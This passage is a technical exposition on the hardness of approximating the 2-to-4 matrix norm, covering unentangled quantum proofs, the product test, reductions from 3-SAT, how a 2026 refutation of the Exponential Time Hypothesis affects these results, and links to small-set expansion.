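*The Collapse of Unentangled Stoquastic Merlin-Arthur Proof Systems* (2026) surveys such protocols for NP-complete problems. In the earliest, by Blier and Tapp, two proofs of O(log v) qubits show that a graph with v vertices has a valid 3-colouring, but the verifier catches a false claim only with probability about 1/v⁶. The theorem of Le Gall, Nakagawa and Nishimura, used in the previous section, improves this to about 1/N. Aaronson and colleagues obtain a constant probability by using more qubits. They remark that a protocol with constant probability and two logarithmic-size proofs could presumably be scaled up to show that QMA(2) equals NEXP.

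### Making the formula robust

An unsatisfiable formula may have a setting that violates only one clause, and a verifier that samples a few clauses would rarely find that clause. Aaronson and colleagues therefore first rewrite the formula using the PCP theorem, in a version due to Dinur. PCP stands for probabilistically checkable proof, a proof so redundant that reading a few random places reveals any error with constant probability. The rewriting keeps a satisfiable formula satisfiable and turns an unsatisfiable one into a formula for which every setting violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses.

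Two more conversions limit each variable to a constant number of clauses and give every clause four literals (variables or negated variables), exactly two of which must be true. If the original formula has O(N) clauses, the new one has R = N · polylog N variables.

An honest proof is a state with one coordinate per variable, equal to +1/√R if the variable is false and −1/√R if it is true. It needs only log₂ R qubits, or about 20 for a million variables. To check a clause without negations, the verifier compares its four coordinates with the vector u = ½(1, 1, 1, 1). A negated variable flips a sign in u. If exactly two literals are true, two of the coordinates are positive and two are negative, so the vector they form is perpendicular to u and the measurement never returns u. If the clause fails, a measurement that lands on these four coordinates returns u with probability 1/4 when the signs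 split three to one, and with probability 1 when they are all the same.

The verifier can measure many clauses at once as long as they share no variables. A constant number of such groups covers the whole formula, and the verifier picks one at random. Every assignment to an unsatisfiable formula violates a fixed fraction of the clauses, so this test rejects with constant probability.

### The birthday problem and the square root

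A single proof of log₂ R qubits would therefore be enough if every proof had the honest form. But a dishonest prover could put all of the state's weight on a few variables whose clauses are easy to satisfy together. Sparse vectors cause the same trouble for direct reductions to the 2-to-4 norm. Here the verifier can detect them, but it needs about √R copies of the proof to do so:

1. Pair up the R coordinates at random.
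2. Measure every copy with the vectors (eᵢ + eⱼ)/√2 and (eᵢ − eⱼ)/√2 for each pair i, j, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.
3. Reject if both the plus vector and the minus vector turn up for the same pair.

In an honest state, the two coordinates of a pair have equal size, so the only possible outcome for that pair is the plus vector if their signs agree and the minus vector if they differ. If exactly one coordinate is zero, both vectors are equally likely, so two copies that land on this pair disagree half the time. If one coordinate is twice the other, they disagree 18% of the time. Aaronson and colleagues prove that in any state far from all honest ones, pairs like these have a substantial share of the weight for at least a third of the possible pairings.

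The test can find a disagreement only if two copies land on the same pair. This is the birthday problem with R/2 days, so it takes about √R copies, and spreading the weight unevenly makes a coincidence more likely. For R = 1,000,000 and evenly spread weight, about 830 copies give a 50% chance of a coincidence. Together they contain about 17,000 qubits, compared with a million bits for the full list of values. The constants in the proof are larger.

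The provers might also send different states instead of copies of one state. To detect this, the verifier uses the swap test, which accepts two states x and y with probability ½ + ½|x·y|². It always accepts identical states and accepts perpendicular ones half the time. The complete verifier randomly chooses to run the clause test, the pairing test or the swap test. It always accepts honest proofs of a satisfiable formula, and rejects any unentangled proofs of an unsatisfiable one with constant probability.

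The birthday argument requires the measurement outcomes to be independent. Entangled proofs could pass every swap test and still never produce the same pair twice when measured. If the verifier did not need a guarantee that the proofs are unentangled, they could be treated as a single proof of √N · polylog N qubits, and an eigenvalue computation would then decide 3-SAT in time exp(√N · polylog N).

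The saving also depends on the structure of 3-SAT. Aaronson and colleagues show that if the verifier can only evaluate the formula as a black box, the proofs need almost N qubits in total. The number of proofs grows with the square root of the number of clauses, so for a formula with N² clauses, the proofs together are no shorter than a list of the variables' values.

### The product test

The rank-one problem allows only two unentangled parts. *Testing product states, quantum Merlin-Arthur games and tensor optimisation* (Harrow and Montanaro, 2010) reduces the number from √N to two by asking each of two provers for a package that contains all K of the original proofs. The two packages are guaranteed to be unentangled with each other, but the proofs within a package may be entangled.

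Their product test detects entanglement within a package by comparing the two. It applies the swap test to the first pieces of both packages, then to the second pieces and so on, and accepts only if every swap test accepts. Suppose that both packages are in the same state, and that its largest squared overlap with any product state is 1 − η. The test then accepts with a probability between

1 − 2η + η² and 1 − η + η² + η^(3/2).

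For η = 0.1, the probability is between 0.81 and about 0.94. The upper bound is useless for large η, but Harrow and Montanaro also prove that the probability is at most 1 − 11η/512. These bounds do not depend on the number of pieces or their sizes, which is essential because the number of pieces grows with N.

For a package of two pieces, the acceptance probability has an exact formula. If the table of the joint state has singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, it equals

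½ + ½(σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …).

The squares of the singular values add up to 1, so the probability is 1 for a product state and 3/4 for the identity divided by √2. It approaches 1/2 when the two pieces are entangled equally across many dimensions. The lifted matrix in the previous section gave almost the same expression, because Barak and colleagues built it from a variant of this test.

The test needs two packages because product states span the whole space, so a one-copy test that accepts every product state with certainty must accept every state with certainty. Harrow and Montanaro show that no two-copy test that always accepts product states rejects other states more often than theirs does.

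In the combined protocol, the verifier flips a coin to decide whether to run the product test or to pick one package at random and run the original check on it. Entangled packages risk failing the product test, while packages close to product states do little better than honest unentangled proofs would. If the original check accepts false claims with probability at most s, the new protocol accepts them with probability at most 1 − (1 − s)²/100, and it still always accepts true claims with honest proofs. Each package has K · log₂ R qubits, which is again √N · polylog N.

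The product test measures the two packages jointly. *Quantum de Finetti Theorems under Local Measurements with Applications* (2012) describes a protocol by Chen and Drucker that measures every proof separately but uses about √N proofs. Harrow and Montanaro prove that no product test can work with only separate measurements and ordinary communication between them. Brandão, Christandl and Yard prove that a verifier limited to such measurements is no more powerful with any constant number of proofs than with one.

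### Repetition

With s = 1/2, the combined protocol still accepts false claims with probability up to 0.9975. The usual remedy is to request many copies of the proofs, check each copy and accept only if every check succeeds. But each prover could entangle the copies within its package. A joint measurement on the first copy from each package can then entangle the remaining copies in one package with those in the other, even though the two packages started out unentangled. This effect, called entanglement swapping, violates the later checks' assumption that the two packages are unentangled.

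Harrow and Montanaro's protocol avoids the problem because the matrix M for its accepting outcome is a sum of terms xx* ⊗ yy*, each of which acts on the two packages separately. So after the verifier accepts one copy, the remaining copies are still unentangled across the packages, and ℓ repetitions lower a bound of s to exactly s^ℓ. It takes 277 repetitions to bring 0.9975 below 1/2, a constant that doesn't change the form √N · polylog N.

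This also settled two open questions about the classes. Harrow and Montanaro conclude that QMA(k) equals QMA(2) whenever k is at least 2 and at most polynomial in the input length, and that repetition can make the errors exponentially small.

### From acceptance probabilities to a matrix norm

The two-proof verifier defines a matrix M. Each proof has √N · polylog N qubits and therefore m = exp(√N · polylog N) coordinates, so M acts on m-by-m tables. A classical computer can write down M in time polynomial in m. If the formula is satisfiable, h_sep(M) is 1; otherwise it is at most 1/2.

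The lift from the previous section converts M into a matrix A with about m⁴ rows. The fourth power of A's norm is 1 in the satisfiable case and at most 3/4 in the unsatisfiable case, so the norm is 1 or at most about 0.931. Lowering h_sep(M) further before the lift would not help much, because a bound of s on h_sep(M) becomes a bound of (1 + s)/2 on the fourth power of the norm, which is never below 1/2. Barak and colleagues widen the gap after the lift by taking the product of k copies of A. With ten copies, the norms in the two cases differ by a factor of more than 2.

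Each copy adds about 4 log m to the logarithm of the number of rows, and the number of copies needed is proportional to log(C/c). The final number of rows n therefore satisfies

log n = √N · polylog N · log(C/c).

This is the matrix size in the formal theorem of Barak and colleagues. In the theorem, they call the reduction polynomial-time, but this can only mean polynomial in the matrix size, since writing the matrix down takes superpolynomial time in N.

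An algorithm that approximates the norm within a constant factor in time n^a can be used to decide whether the formula is satisfiable in time exp(a√N · polylog N), which has the same form as before. If the polylog factor were (log₂ N)³, then √N · (log₂ N)³ would be smaller than N only for formulas with more than about 600 million variables. The implication therefore concerns how running times grow, and it would not make a fast norm algorithm useful for solving 3-SAT formulas of ordinary size.

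### Larger factors and longer running times

The same reduction covers cruder approximations and slower algorithms. Suppose that an algorithm achieves the norm factor exp((log n)^ε) in time n^((log n)^δ), where ε and δ are fixed exponents that are at least 0, with ε below 1. (This δ is unrelated to the gap in the previous section.) For the reduction to be of use, log(C/c) must be about (log n)^ε. Leaving out polylog factors, the matrix size then satisfies

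log n = √N · (log n)^ε, so log n = N^(1/(2(1−ε))).

The algorithm's running time is exp((log n)^(1+δ)), so it decides 3-SAT in time

exp(N^γ), where γ = (1 + δ) / (2(1 − ε)).

The exponent γ is below 1 exactly when 1 + δ < 2 − 2ε, or equivalently 2ε + δ < 1. Barak and colleagues state this condition in their informal version of the theorem. The omitted factors multiply the exponent N^γ by a power of log N, but the product still grows more slowly than N whenever γ is below 1.

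| ε | δ | Norm factor | Time of the norm algorithm | log n | Time for 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | constant | polynomial | N^(1/2) | exp(N^(1/2)) |
| 1/4 | 0 | exp((log n)^(1/4)) | polynomial | N^(2/3) | exp(N^(2/3)) |
| 0 | 1/2 | constant | n^((log n)^(1/2)) | N^(1/2) | exp(N^(3/4)) |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | exp((log n)^(1/4)) | n^((log n)^(1/4)) | N^(2/3) | exp(N^(5/6)) |
| 1/2 | 0 | exp((log n)^(1/2)) | polynomial | N | exp(N) |
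| 0 | 1 | constant | n^(log n) | N^(1/2) | exp(N) |

When ε and δ are both 1/4, γ is 5/6. The reduction then takes about N^(1/6) copies, so log n = √N · N^(1/6) = N^(2/3). For N = 1,000,000, ignoring polylog factors, the exponent in the 3-SAT time is 100,000, compared with 1,000 when ε = δ = 0.

In the last two rows, the resulting 3-SAT algorithm is no faster than trying every setting of the variables, so the reduction provides no evidence against such norm algorithms. In particular, it can't rule out a constant-factor approximation in quasi-polynomial time n^(log n), because a matrix with n rows encodes a formula with only about (log n)² variables, and trying all their settings already takes quasi-polynomial time.

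For polynomial-time algorithms, the argument shows hardness of approximating the norm within a factor of exp((log n)^ε) for every ε below 1/2. Hopkins and Tiegel round this to 2^(√(log n)). The argument can't give a factor that is a power of n, such as n^0.01, because that would require log(C/c) to be proportional to log n. With one copy, log(C/c) is constant while log n is about √N, and extra copies increase both in the same proportion.

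The result also extends to subspaces. Barak and colleagues place a scaled copy of A on top of a random Gaussian matrix, whose output has a nearly constant ratio of expectation 4-norm to expectation 2-norm, about 3^(1/4), or 1.316. The task is then to decide whether the largest ratio in a subspace is close to 1.316 or above any chosen constant. The reduction becomes randomized, but the logarithm of the dimension still grows as √N · polylog N. The subspace has no special connection to a graph, so this does not show that small-set expansion on graphs is hard.

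### What a fast algorithm would mean for QMA(2)

The reduction starts from an acceptance probability, so it applies to every problem in QMA(2), not only to 3-SAT. For an input of length ℓ, the proofs have poly(ℓ) qubits, so the matrix A has 2^(poly(ℓ)) rows. A constant-factor approximation in quasi-polynomial time would then take 2^(poly(ℓ)) steps. Hopkins and Tiegel point out that this would place QMA(2) in EXP, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in exponential time. For QMA(2) problems in general, honest proofs may be accepted with a probability just below 1, but Barak and colleagues note that the lift still works in that case.

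Such a result would be a major advance on the simple upper bound NEXP, which comes from guessing every coordinate of both proofs. *The power of unentanglement without destructive interference* (2026) still describes that bound as the best known for QMA(2). *Semidefinite extension complexity of the separable set, with applications to approximate disentanglers* (2026) instead states the best bounds in terms of quantum versions of the polynomial hierarchy, a family of classes that extends NP. If QMA(2) equaled NEXP, a quasi-polynomial algorithm for the norm would imply that EXP equals NEXP. That would be strong evidence against such an algorithm, but nobody has proved that QMA(2) equals NEXP.

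*The Collapse of Unentangled Stoquastic Merlin-Arthur Proof Systems* shows that a single proof can replace any polynomial number of unentangled ones if the verifier is stoquastic, which roughly means that it makes no use of destructive interference. For general verifiers, *A quantum oracle separation between QMA(2) and QMA* gives evidence that two unentangled proofs are more powerful than one. It constructs a quantum oracle, a black-box operation that the verifier may apply, for which this is true. This does not rule out a fast norm algorithm, because such an algorithm receives all the entries of its matrix and would only have to place QMA(2) in EXP, not in QMA.

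The same work does limit one natural approach to estimating h_sep(M), which uses a disentangler. A disentangler is a physical operation that maps every input state to a nearly separable state and can approximately produce every separable state. With one, h_sep(M) could be estimated for every M by finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix acting on the disentangler's inputs. Aaronson and colleagues proved that no perfect disentangler exists in finite dimensions, and the approximate ones they constructed need exponentially more input qubits than output qubits. The oracle result also implies strong lower bounds on the size of approximate disentanglers.

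### Best separable state

A polynomial-time constant-factor algorithm for the norm could also be used on the best separable state problem, to decide in polynomial time whether h_sep(M) is 1 or at most 1/2. This is because the lift and a constant number of copies turn a matrix M on m-by-m tables into a matrix A of size polynomial in m.

Harrow and Montanaro list more than a dozen problems that are equivalent or closely related to this one. They include computing the least entropy that a noisy quantum channel can produce, finding the lowest energy of a large system in which all particles interact in the same way, and deciding whether a mixed state (a random mixture of states) is separable. They suggest an alternative title for their paper, "Detecting pure entanglement is easy, so detecting mixed entanglement is hard". The easy part is the product test, and the hardness of estimating h_sep follows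 from it.

The connection is weaker in the opposite direction. By the rank-one form of the norm in the previous section, ‖A‖₂→₄⁴ is the separable value of the matrix B = Σ (aᵢaᵢᵀ ⊗ aᵢaᵢᵀ). But algorithms for the best separable state problem usually have an additive error, measured on a scale where the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is 1. *Optimal Quantum de Finetti Theorems via Argmax Rounding* (2026) analyses one such method, which replaces each system by many interchangeable copies, averages M over all pairs of copies and computes the largest eigenvalue. The result is at least h_sep(M), and the excess shrinks as the number of copies grows.

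An algorithm that approximates h_sep to within a small additive error may not approximate the norm to within a constant factor, because on this scale the norm can be smaller than that error. For the evenly spread unit rows in the first section, the largest eigenvalue of B equals σ²r², so in high dimensions a small additive error again exceeds the true maximum.

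## How hard 3-SAT must be for the result to hold

The constant-gap reduction is evidence against a fast norm algorithm only if 3-SAT is hard enough. Barak and colleagues assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which makes it hard enough, and Hopkins and Tiegel still cited the result as conditional on ETH in May 2026. With ETH refuted, the result needs a different assumption about 3-SAT.

### The hypothesis and its refutation

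Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It asserts that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT on N variables takes at least 2^(cN) steps in the worst case. The constant may be small. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.618^N steps, or 2^(0.694N), and later algorithms lowered the 0.694 further. Under ETH, no algorithm can lower it below c.

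In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found algorithms that go below every such floor. For a formula with M clauses, OpenAI's algorithm runs in time

(N+M)^O(1) · 2^(O(N log log N / √log N)),

and it works for clauses of any fixed length, not only three. The exponent divided by N is log log N / √log N, up to a constant. This ratio tends to zero, though slowly. When M is proportional to N, as in the formulas that the norm reduction uses, the exponent improves to O(N/√log N). The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

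*Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that a proof in the proof-checking language Lean covers a slightly weaker bound, with (log log N)² in place of log log N. This bound still refutes ETH. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the other proof. An internal Claude model found the core of that proof on October 16 without human input. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an elementary, self-contained, 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted in November.

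### How the algorithm works

If a formula's variables fell into two groups and no clause contained variables from both, one could count the solutions for each group and multiply the two counts. Hard formulas don't split like this, so OpenAI's main construction deforms the formula until it does, and then recovers the original formula's count.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate this with two clauses, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", where each variable is 0 or 1. Each clause scores 1 if a setting satisfies it and 0 otherwise, so the first clause's score is 1 − (1−x₁)(1−x₂). Multiplying the two scores and adding over all eight settings gives the number of solutions, which is 5. They then replace x₂, only in the second clause, with the blend (1−T)x₂ + Tx₃.

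- When x₃ = 1, the second score is 1 whatever T is, and three settings of x₁ and x₂ satisfy the first clause. These contribute 3.
- When x₃ = 0, the second score is (1−T)x₂. The two settings with x₂ = 1 contribute 2(1−T).

The total is 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only x₃, so the formula splits and the total is the product of two small counts, 3 × 1 = 3. Since the slope is −2, the total at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5.

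For larger formulas, the total is a polynomial of higher degree in T, and the algorithm must compute its value and several derivatives at a number of splitting points. The groups also can't be separated completely, so clauses may still depend on a few summaries of other groups, such as how many of a group's variables equal 1. The algorithm tries every combination of summary values. Larger groups take longer to count, while smaller ones need more summaries or more derivatives. OpenAI's construction balances these effects with about √log N / (log log N)² groups. Trying all settings of one group then takes 2 to the power N(log log N)²/√log N, up to a constant in the exponent. The Lean proof covers this bound. A different method in an appendix saves a factor of log log N by combining small tables of numbers along a network.

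In a simplified proof whose abstract Cook quotes, Shiva Kintali aims only for time 2^(εN) for each fixed ε > 0. Among other tools, the proof uses sparsification, which breaks a formula with many clauses into several formulas with few clauses each.

### The sizes at which it helps

The algorithm gives no advantage on any formula that a computer could store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's parameter choices that the faster version is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. For the version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables.

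The guaranteed speedup over exhaustive search also begins only at enormous input sizes. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof of the faster version and found that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the guaranteed time stays above 2^N until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. Better constants may lower these thresholds, but *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), which works on lowering them, still estimates that algorithms of Anthropic's type gain nothing for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

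The thresholds don't save ETH or the old form of the norm theorem, because both concern the limit of large N.

### The assumption that replaces it

The reduction turns a good norm algorithm into a 3-SAT algorithm that takes time exp(N^γ), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, for some γ below 1. The October algorithms are much slower, because their exponent is N/√log N up to a constant factor, which eventually exceeds N^γ by any factor for every fixed γ below 1. With natural logarithms and all constants set to 1, N/√log N is about 269,000 at N = 1,000,000, while N^0.5 is 1,000. The difference takes longer to appear when γ is close to 1, and N/√log N does not overtake N^0.99 until N is about 10^122.

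So the theorem holds if 3-SAT has no algorithm running in time 2^(N^γ′) for some γ′ slightly above the relevant γ. The gap between γ′ and γ absorbs the logarithmic factors. Barak and colleagues had already remarked that their results hold under weaker assumptions than ETH.

The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which covers every γ below 1 at once, is older than ETH. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured in 1990 that satisfiability for formulas of length L cannot be solved in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above 0. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove that this hypothesis is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT on N variables. They also prove a general rule for carrying old lower bounds over to the hypothesis, which allows a reduction to take time 2^(s^α) for any fixed α below 1, where s is the number of variables plus clauses.

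The rule also applies to the reduction for the 2-to-4 norm, which is not among their examples. For a constant gap, this reduction takes time exp(√s · polylog s), so α can be any constant above 1/2. The logarithm of the number of rows n is about √s, so the rule excludes constant-factor approximation in time n^((log n)^(1−ε)) for every ε above 0. The same argument covers growing factors. The informal theorem of Barak and colleagues therefore still holds, with the same condition 2ε + δ < 1, if the Satisfiability Hypothesis replaces ETH. The version about subspaces uses a randomized reduction, so there the hypothesis must also exclude randomized algorithms.

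The norm reduction starts from formulas with O(N) clauses, but a 3-SAT formula can have about N³, which matters if we assume less than the full hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues use a form of sparsification that replaces such a formula with 2^(O(N^(1−θ))) formulas of O(N^(1+Cθ)) clauses each, where C is a constant and θ can be any fixed number between 0 and 1. Suppose a norm algorithm solves formulas of size s in time 2^(√s), ignoring logarithms. Then the number of formulas has exponent N^(1−θ), and the time for each has exponent N^((1+Cθ)/2). These are equal at θ = 1/(C+2), where the total exponent is N^((C+1)/(C+2)).

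That power is below 1 but may be well above 1/2; for example, it would be 11/12 if C were 10. This loss doesn't affect the full Satisfiability Hypothesis, which excludes every power below 1. But it does weaken the result if we assume hardness only for one particular γ, so that assumption should refer to formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to N.

### How much each claim needs

Stearns and Hunt define a problem's power index as the infimum of the exponents α for which the problem can be solved in about 2^(L^α) steps. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the index is 1 for 3-SAT formulas with O(N) clauses. If the index is instead some β < 1, part of the norm theorem still holds. Solving γ = (1+δ)/(2(1−ε)) for each kind of algorithm gives the following limits.

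| Power index β of sparse 3-SAT | Norm factors excluded in polynomial time | Running times excluded for a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | exp((log n)^ε) for ε below 1/2 | n^((log n)^δ) for δ below 1 |
| 0.9 | exp((log n)^ε) for ε below 4/9 | n^((log n)^δ) for δ below 0.8 |
| 0.75 | exp((log n)^ε) for ε below 1/3 | n^((log n)^δ) for δ below 0.5 |
| 0.6 | exp((log n)^ε) for ε below 1/6 | n^((log n)^δ) for δ below 0.2 |
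| 0.5 or less | None | None |

The most important claim, that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant factor, needs only an index above 1/2. It would be unaffected even if a better 3-SAT algorithm reduced the exponent in the running time from N/√log N to N^0.6. Hardness for factors close to 2^(√(log n)) is much more sensitive to faster 3-SAT algorithms, because it needs an index close to 1.

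Brunner and colleagues suggest fallback assumptions in case the Satisfiability Hypothesis fails too. The weakest is that the power index is positive. This would still rule out quasi-polynomial algorithms for satisfiability, but it would help with the 2-to-4 norm problem only if the index were known to exceed 1/2.

### Whether the endpoint is lost

Even when ETH was credible, the published reduction did not quite reach the endpoint 2^(√(log n)), to which Hopkins and Tiegel round the excluded factor. Write the polylog factor in the reduction as (log N)^a, and let κ be the logarithm of the norm factor, so that

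log n = κ · √N · (log N)^a.

At the endpoint, κ is about √(log n), and solving for log n gives N(log N)^(2a). A polynomial-time norm algorithm would then decide 3-SAT in time exp(N(log N)^(2a)), which for any positive a is slower than trying every setting. To get a contradiction with ETH, log n had to stay below a small multiple of N. The largest factor that ETH excluded by this argument was therefore about

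exp(√(log n) / (log log n)^a).

The refutation moves this limit slightly further from the endpoint. If sparse 3-SAT cannot be solved much faster than OpenAI's bound of 2^(O(N/√log N)), then log n must stay below about N/√log N. The same calculation then gives a factor of about exp(√(log n) / (log log n)^(a+1/4)), which has an extra factor of (log log n)^(1/4) in the exponent's denominator.

Excluding approximation factors near 2^(√(log n)) requires more than the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which ignores logarithmic factors and so gives only exp((log n)^ε) for each fixed ε below 1/2. Brunner and colleagues describe a finer family of hypotheses by Xiaoyu Li, which rule out running times of 2^(L/(log L)^c), where L is the total number of literals and c is a chosen constant. The new algorithms refute the hypotheses with c below 1/2 and leave the rest open. Any of those still open would, if true,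 keep the excluded factor at 2^(√(log n)), up to powers of log log n in the exponent. The endpoint as cited is therefore approximate, and the approximation is reasonable only for readers who accept a hypothesis of Li's kind.

### How far to trust the new assumption

The obvious objection is that people believed ETH because decades of work had produced no algorithm to contradict it, and they might now believe the Satisfiability Hypothesis for much the same reason. New algorithms refuted ETH in October despite that evidence. It seems one could keep retreating indefinitely to the nearest hypothesis that the latest algorithms don't refute.

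Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the failure of ETH doesn't make its implications false. This is correct, but it isn't evidence that any particular implication is true, and some have turned out to be false. For example, Cluster Editing asks whether at most k edge changes can turn a graph into separate cliques, and ETH implied that solving it takes time exponential in k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) disproves that bound by showing how to convert any 3-SAT algorithm into one for Cluster Editing.

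No comparable conversion is known for the norm. The direct one uses a formula that describes a candidate vector, which needs at least one variable for each of the vector's d coordinates, so the new algorithm's guaranteed time would exceed 2^(d^γ) for every γ below 1. Fortnow similarly notes that reducing Subset Sum and the Traveling Salesman problem to 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new algorithm to help. For the speedup to reach every problem in NP, the exponent in the 3-SAT running time would have to grow more slowly than any fixed power of N, and the October algorithms are far from that.

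The size of the remaining gap answers the objection better. ETH failed by a factor of roughly √log N in the exponent, while the constant-factor claim fails only if someone saves nearly a factor of √N there. Follow-up work has so far focused on simpler proofs and smaller constants. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (late November 2026) notes that the reported algorithms do not save a fixed power of N in the exponent, and no 3-SAT algorithm published by early December does.

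No one has given a good reason why they couldn't. Dias and Lima prove that one form of OpenAI's method, which scores every clause directly, almost always takes at least 2^(c√N) steps, for some constant c above 0, on random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable. Its true running time could be near this lower bound or near the proved upper bound, and the lower bound does not apply to OpenAI's other two methods. Even this lower bound allows a power index of 1/2, at which the reduction stops giving evidence about the norm. The constant-factor claim still looks likely to be true, but less likely than it did in September 2026, and the claim for factors near 2^(√(log n)) looks less likely still.

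## The link to small-set expansion in graphs

Even if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, the reduction from 3-SAT does not rule out a quasi-polynomial algorithm. A graph problem also provides evidence against such an algorithm. Barak and colleagues showed that a good approximation of the 2-to-4 norm could be used to detect whether a graph contains a small, nearly isolated group of vertices. The matrix in their reduction has only one row per vertex, so if detecting such groups is NP-hard, approximating the norm within a constant factor is NP-hard too.

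### The expansion of a vertex set

Suppose every vertex of a graph has the same number of neighbours. The measure μ(S) of a vertex set S is the fraction of the graph's n vertices in S. The expansion Φ(S) is the probability that a random neighbour of a random vertex in S lies outside S. It is 0 if no edges leave S and 1 if no edges lie inside S.

Suppose a graph has 1,000 vertices in 100 separate cliques of ten. Each clique has measure 0.01 and expansion 0. If we instead join every vertex to every other, any set of ten vertices has expansion 990/999, or about 0.99, because 990 of each member's 999 neighbours are outside the set.

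A small-set expander is a graph in which every set below a certain measure has expansion close to 1. Larger sets may not expand. For example, in a graph made of two separate cliques of 500 vertices, each clique has expansion 0, but any set of ten vertices has expansion at least 0.98.

The expansion of a given set is easy to compute. The difficulty is the number of sets, since 1,000 vertices already have about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of size ten. Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer proposed the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis (SSEH) in 2010. In the form used by *Two (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction* (2026), it asserts that for every η between 0 and 1/2 there is a measure δ for which it is NP-hard to distinguish

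- graphs in which some set of measure δ has expansion at most η, from
- graphs in which every set of measure δ has expansion at least 1 − η.

With η = 0.01, the problem is to decide whether some set of measure δ has at least 99% of its edges inside it or every such set has at least 99% of its edges leaving it. The hypothesis lets δ depend on η, so an algorithm that works only for sets of measure above 0.001 would not refute it. Refuting it requires an η for which the problem is tractable at every δ.

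### From a graph to a subspace

The normalized adjacency matrix G has a row and a column for each vertex. The entry for two neighbouring vertices is 1/d, where d is the number of neighbours that every vertex has, and all other entries are 0. A vector f assigns a number to each vertex, and Gf assigns to each vertex the average of f over its neighbours. The eigenvalues of G lie between −1 and 1. Averaging barely changes an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is close to 1, so the values of such a vector tend to vary little along edges.

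For a threshold λ above 0, such as 1/2, the top eigenspace is the span of the eigenvectors with eigenvalue at least λ. The projector P maps each vector to the nearest vector in that space. In expectation norms, the 2-to-4 norm of P is the largest ratio of 4-norm to 2-norm among vectors in the top eigenspace.

For the graph of 100 cliques, the top eigenspace consists of the vectors that are constant on each clique, because every other eigenvalue is −1/9. The largest ratio among these vectors is 100^(1/4), or about 3.16, and it is reached by a vector that is 1 on a single clique and 0 elsewhere. For the two large cliques, the largest ratio is 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. For the complete graph, the top eigenspace contains only constant vectors, so the ratio is 1. Counting the large eigenvalues would also separate these three graphs, but it is not a reliable test in general because some small-set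 expanders have many large eigenvalues.

### A bounded norm implies expansion

If the top eigenspace contains no spiky vector, every small set expands. This result predates the work of Barak and colleagues, who include a short proof. Let C be the 2-to-4 norm of P. Let S be a set of measure μ, and let f be its indicator, the vector that is 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. Write ⟨u, v⟩ for the average of u(x)v(x) over all vertices x, and ‖u‖ for the expectation 2-norm.

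1. The quantity ⟨f, Gf⟩ is the probability that a random vertex and a random neighbour of it both lie in S. It therefore equals μ(1 − Φ(S)).
2. Split f into f′ = Pf and the remainder f″, which is a combination of eigenvectors with eigenvalues below λ. Multiplying by G does not mix the two parts, so ⟨f, Gf⟩ is at most ‖f′‖² + λ‖f″‖², which is at most ‖f′‖² + λμ.
3. The two parts are perpendicular, so ‖f′‖² = ⟨f′, f⟩. By Hölder's inequality, this is at most the 4-norm of f′ times the 4/3-norm of f. The 4-norm of f′ is at most C‖f′‖, and the 4/3-norm of f is μ^(3/4). Hence ‖f′‖² ≤ C²μ^(3/2).
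4. Combining these bounds and dividing by μ gives

Φ(S) ≥ 1 − λ − C²√μ.

For example, if C = 2 and λ = 0.1, every set of measure 1/10,000 has expansion at least 0.86. Barak and colleagues prove that if C is at most ε/δ^(1/4), then every set of measure at most δ has expansion at least 1 − λ − ε².

The same inequality gives a lower bound on the norm when a graph has a non-expanding set. If some set of measure μ has expansion at most 0.1, then at λ = 1/2 the norm is at least √0.4/μ^(1/4), or about 0.63/μ^(1/4). The proof also shows that the vector f′, the projection of the set's indicator onto the top eigenspace, is this spiky.

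### Expansion implies a bounded norm

The converse, which was new, is that for the 2-to-4 norm there is a constant c > 0 such that if every set of measure at most δ has expansion above 1 − cλ⁸, then the norm of P is at most 2/√δ. Equivalently, if the top eigenspace contains a vector whose 4-norm is more than 2/√δ times its 2-norm, then some set of measure at most δ keeps at least a fraction cλ⁸ of its edges inside.

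To find the set, let f be the spikiest vector in the top eigenspace, scaled so that the average of f² is 1. Suppose that its 4-norm is above 2/√δ, so the average of f⁴ is above 16/δ². Let U be the set of vertices where |f| is at least 1/√δ. U has measure at most δ, since otherwise the average of f² would exceed 1. Outside U, f⁴ is below 1/δ², so U accounts for more than 15/16 of the average of f⁴.

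The next step is to undo one round of averaging. Every eigenvalue of G on the top eigenspace is at least λ, so this space contains a vector g with Gg = f and ‖g‖ at most 1/λ. The value of f at each vertex is the average of g over the vertex's neighbours.

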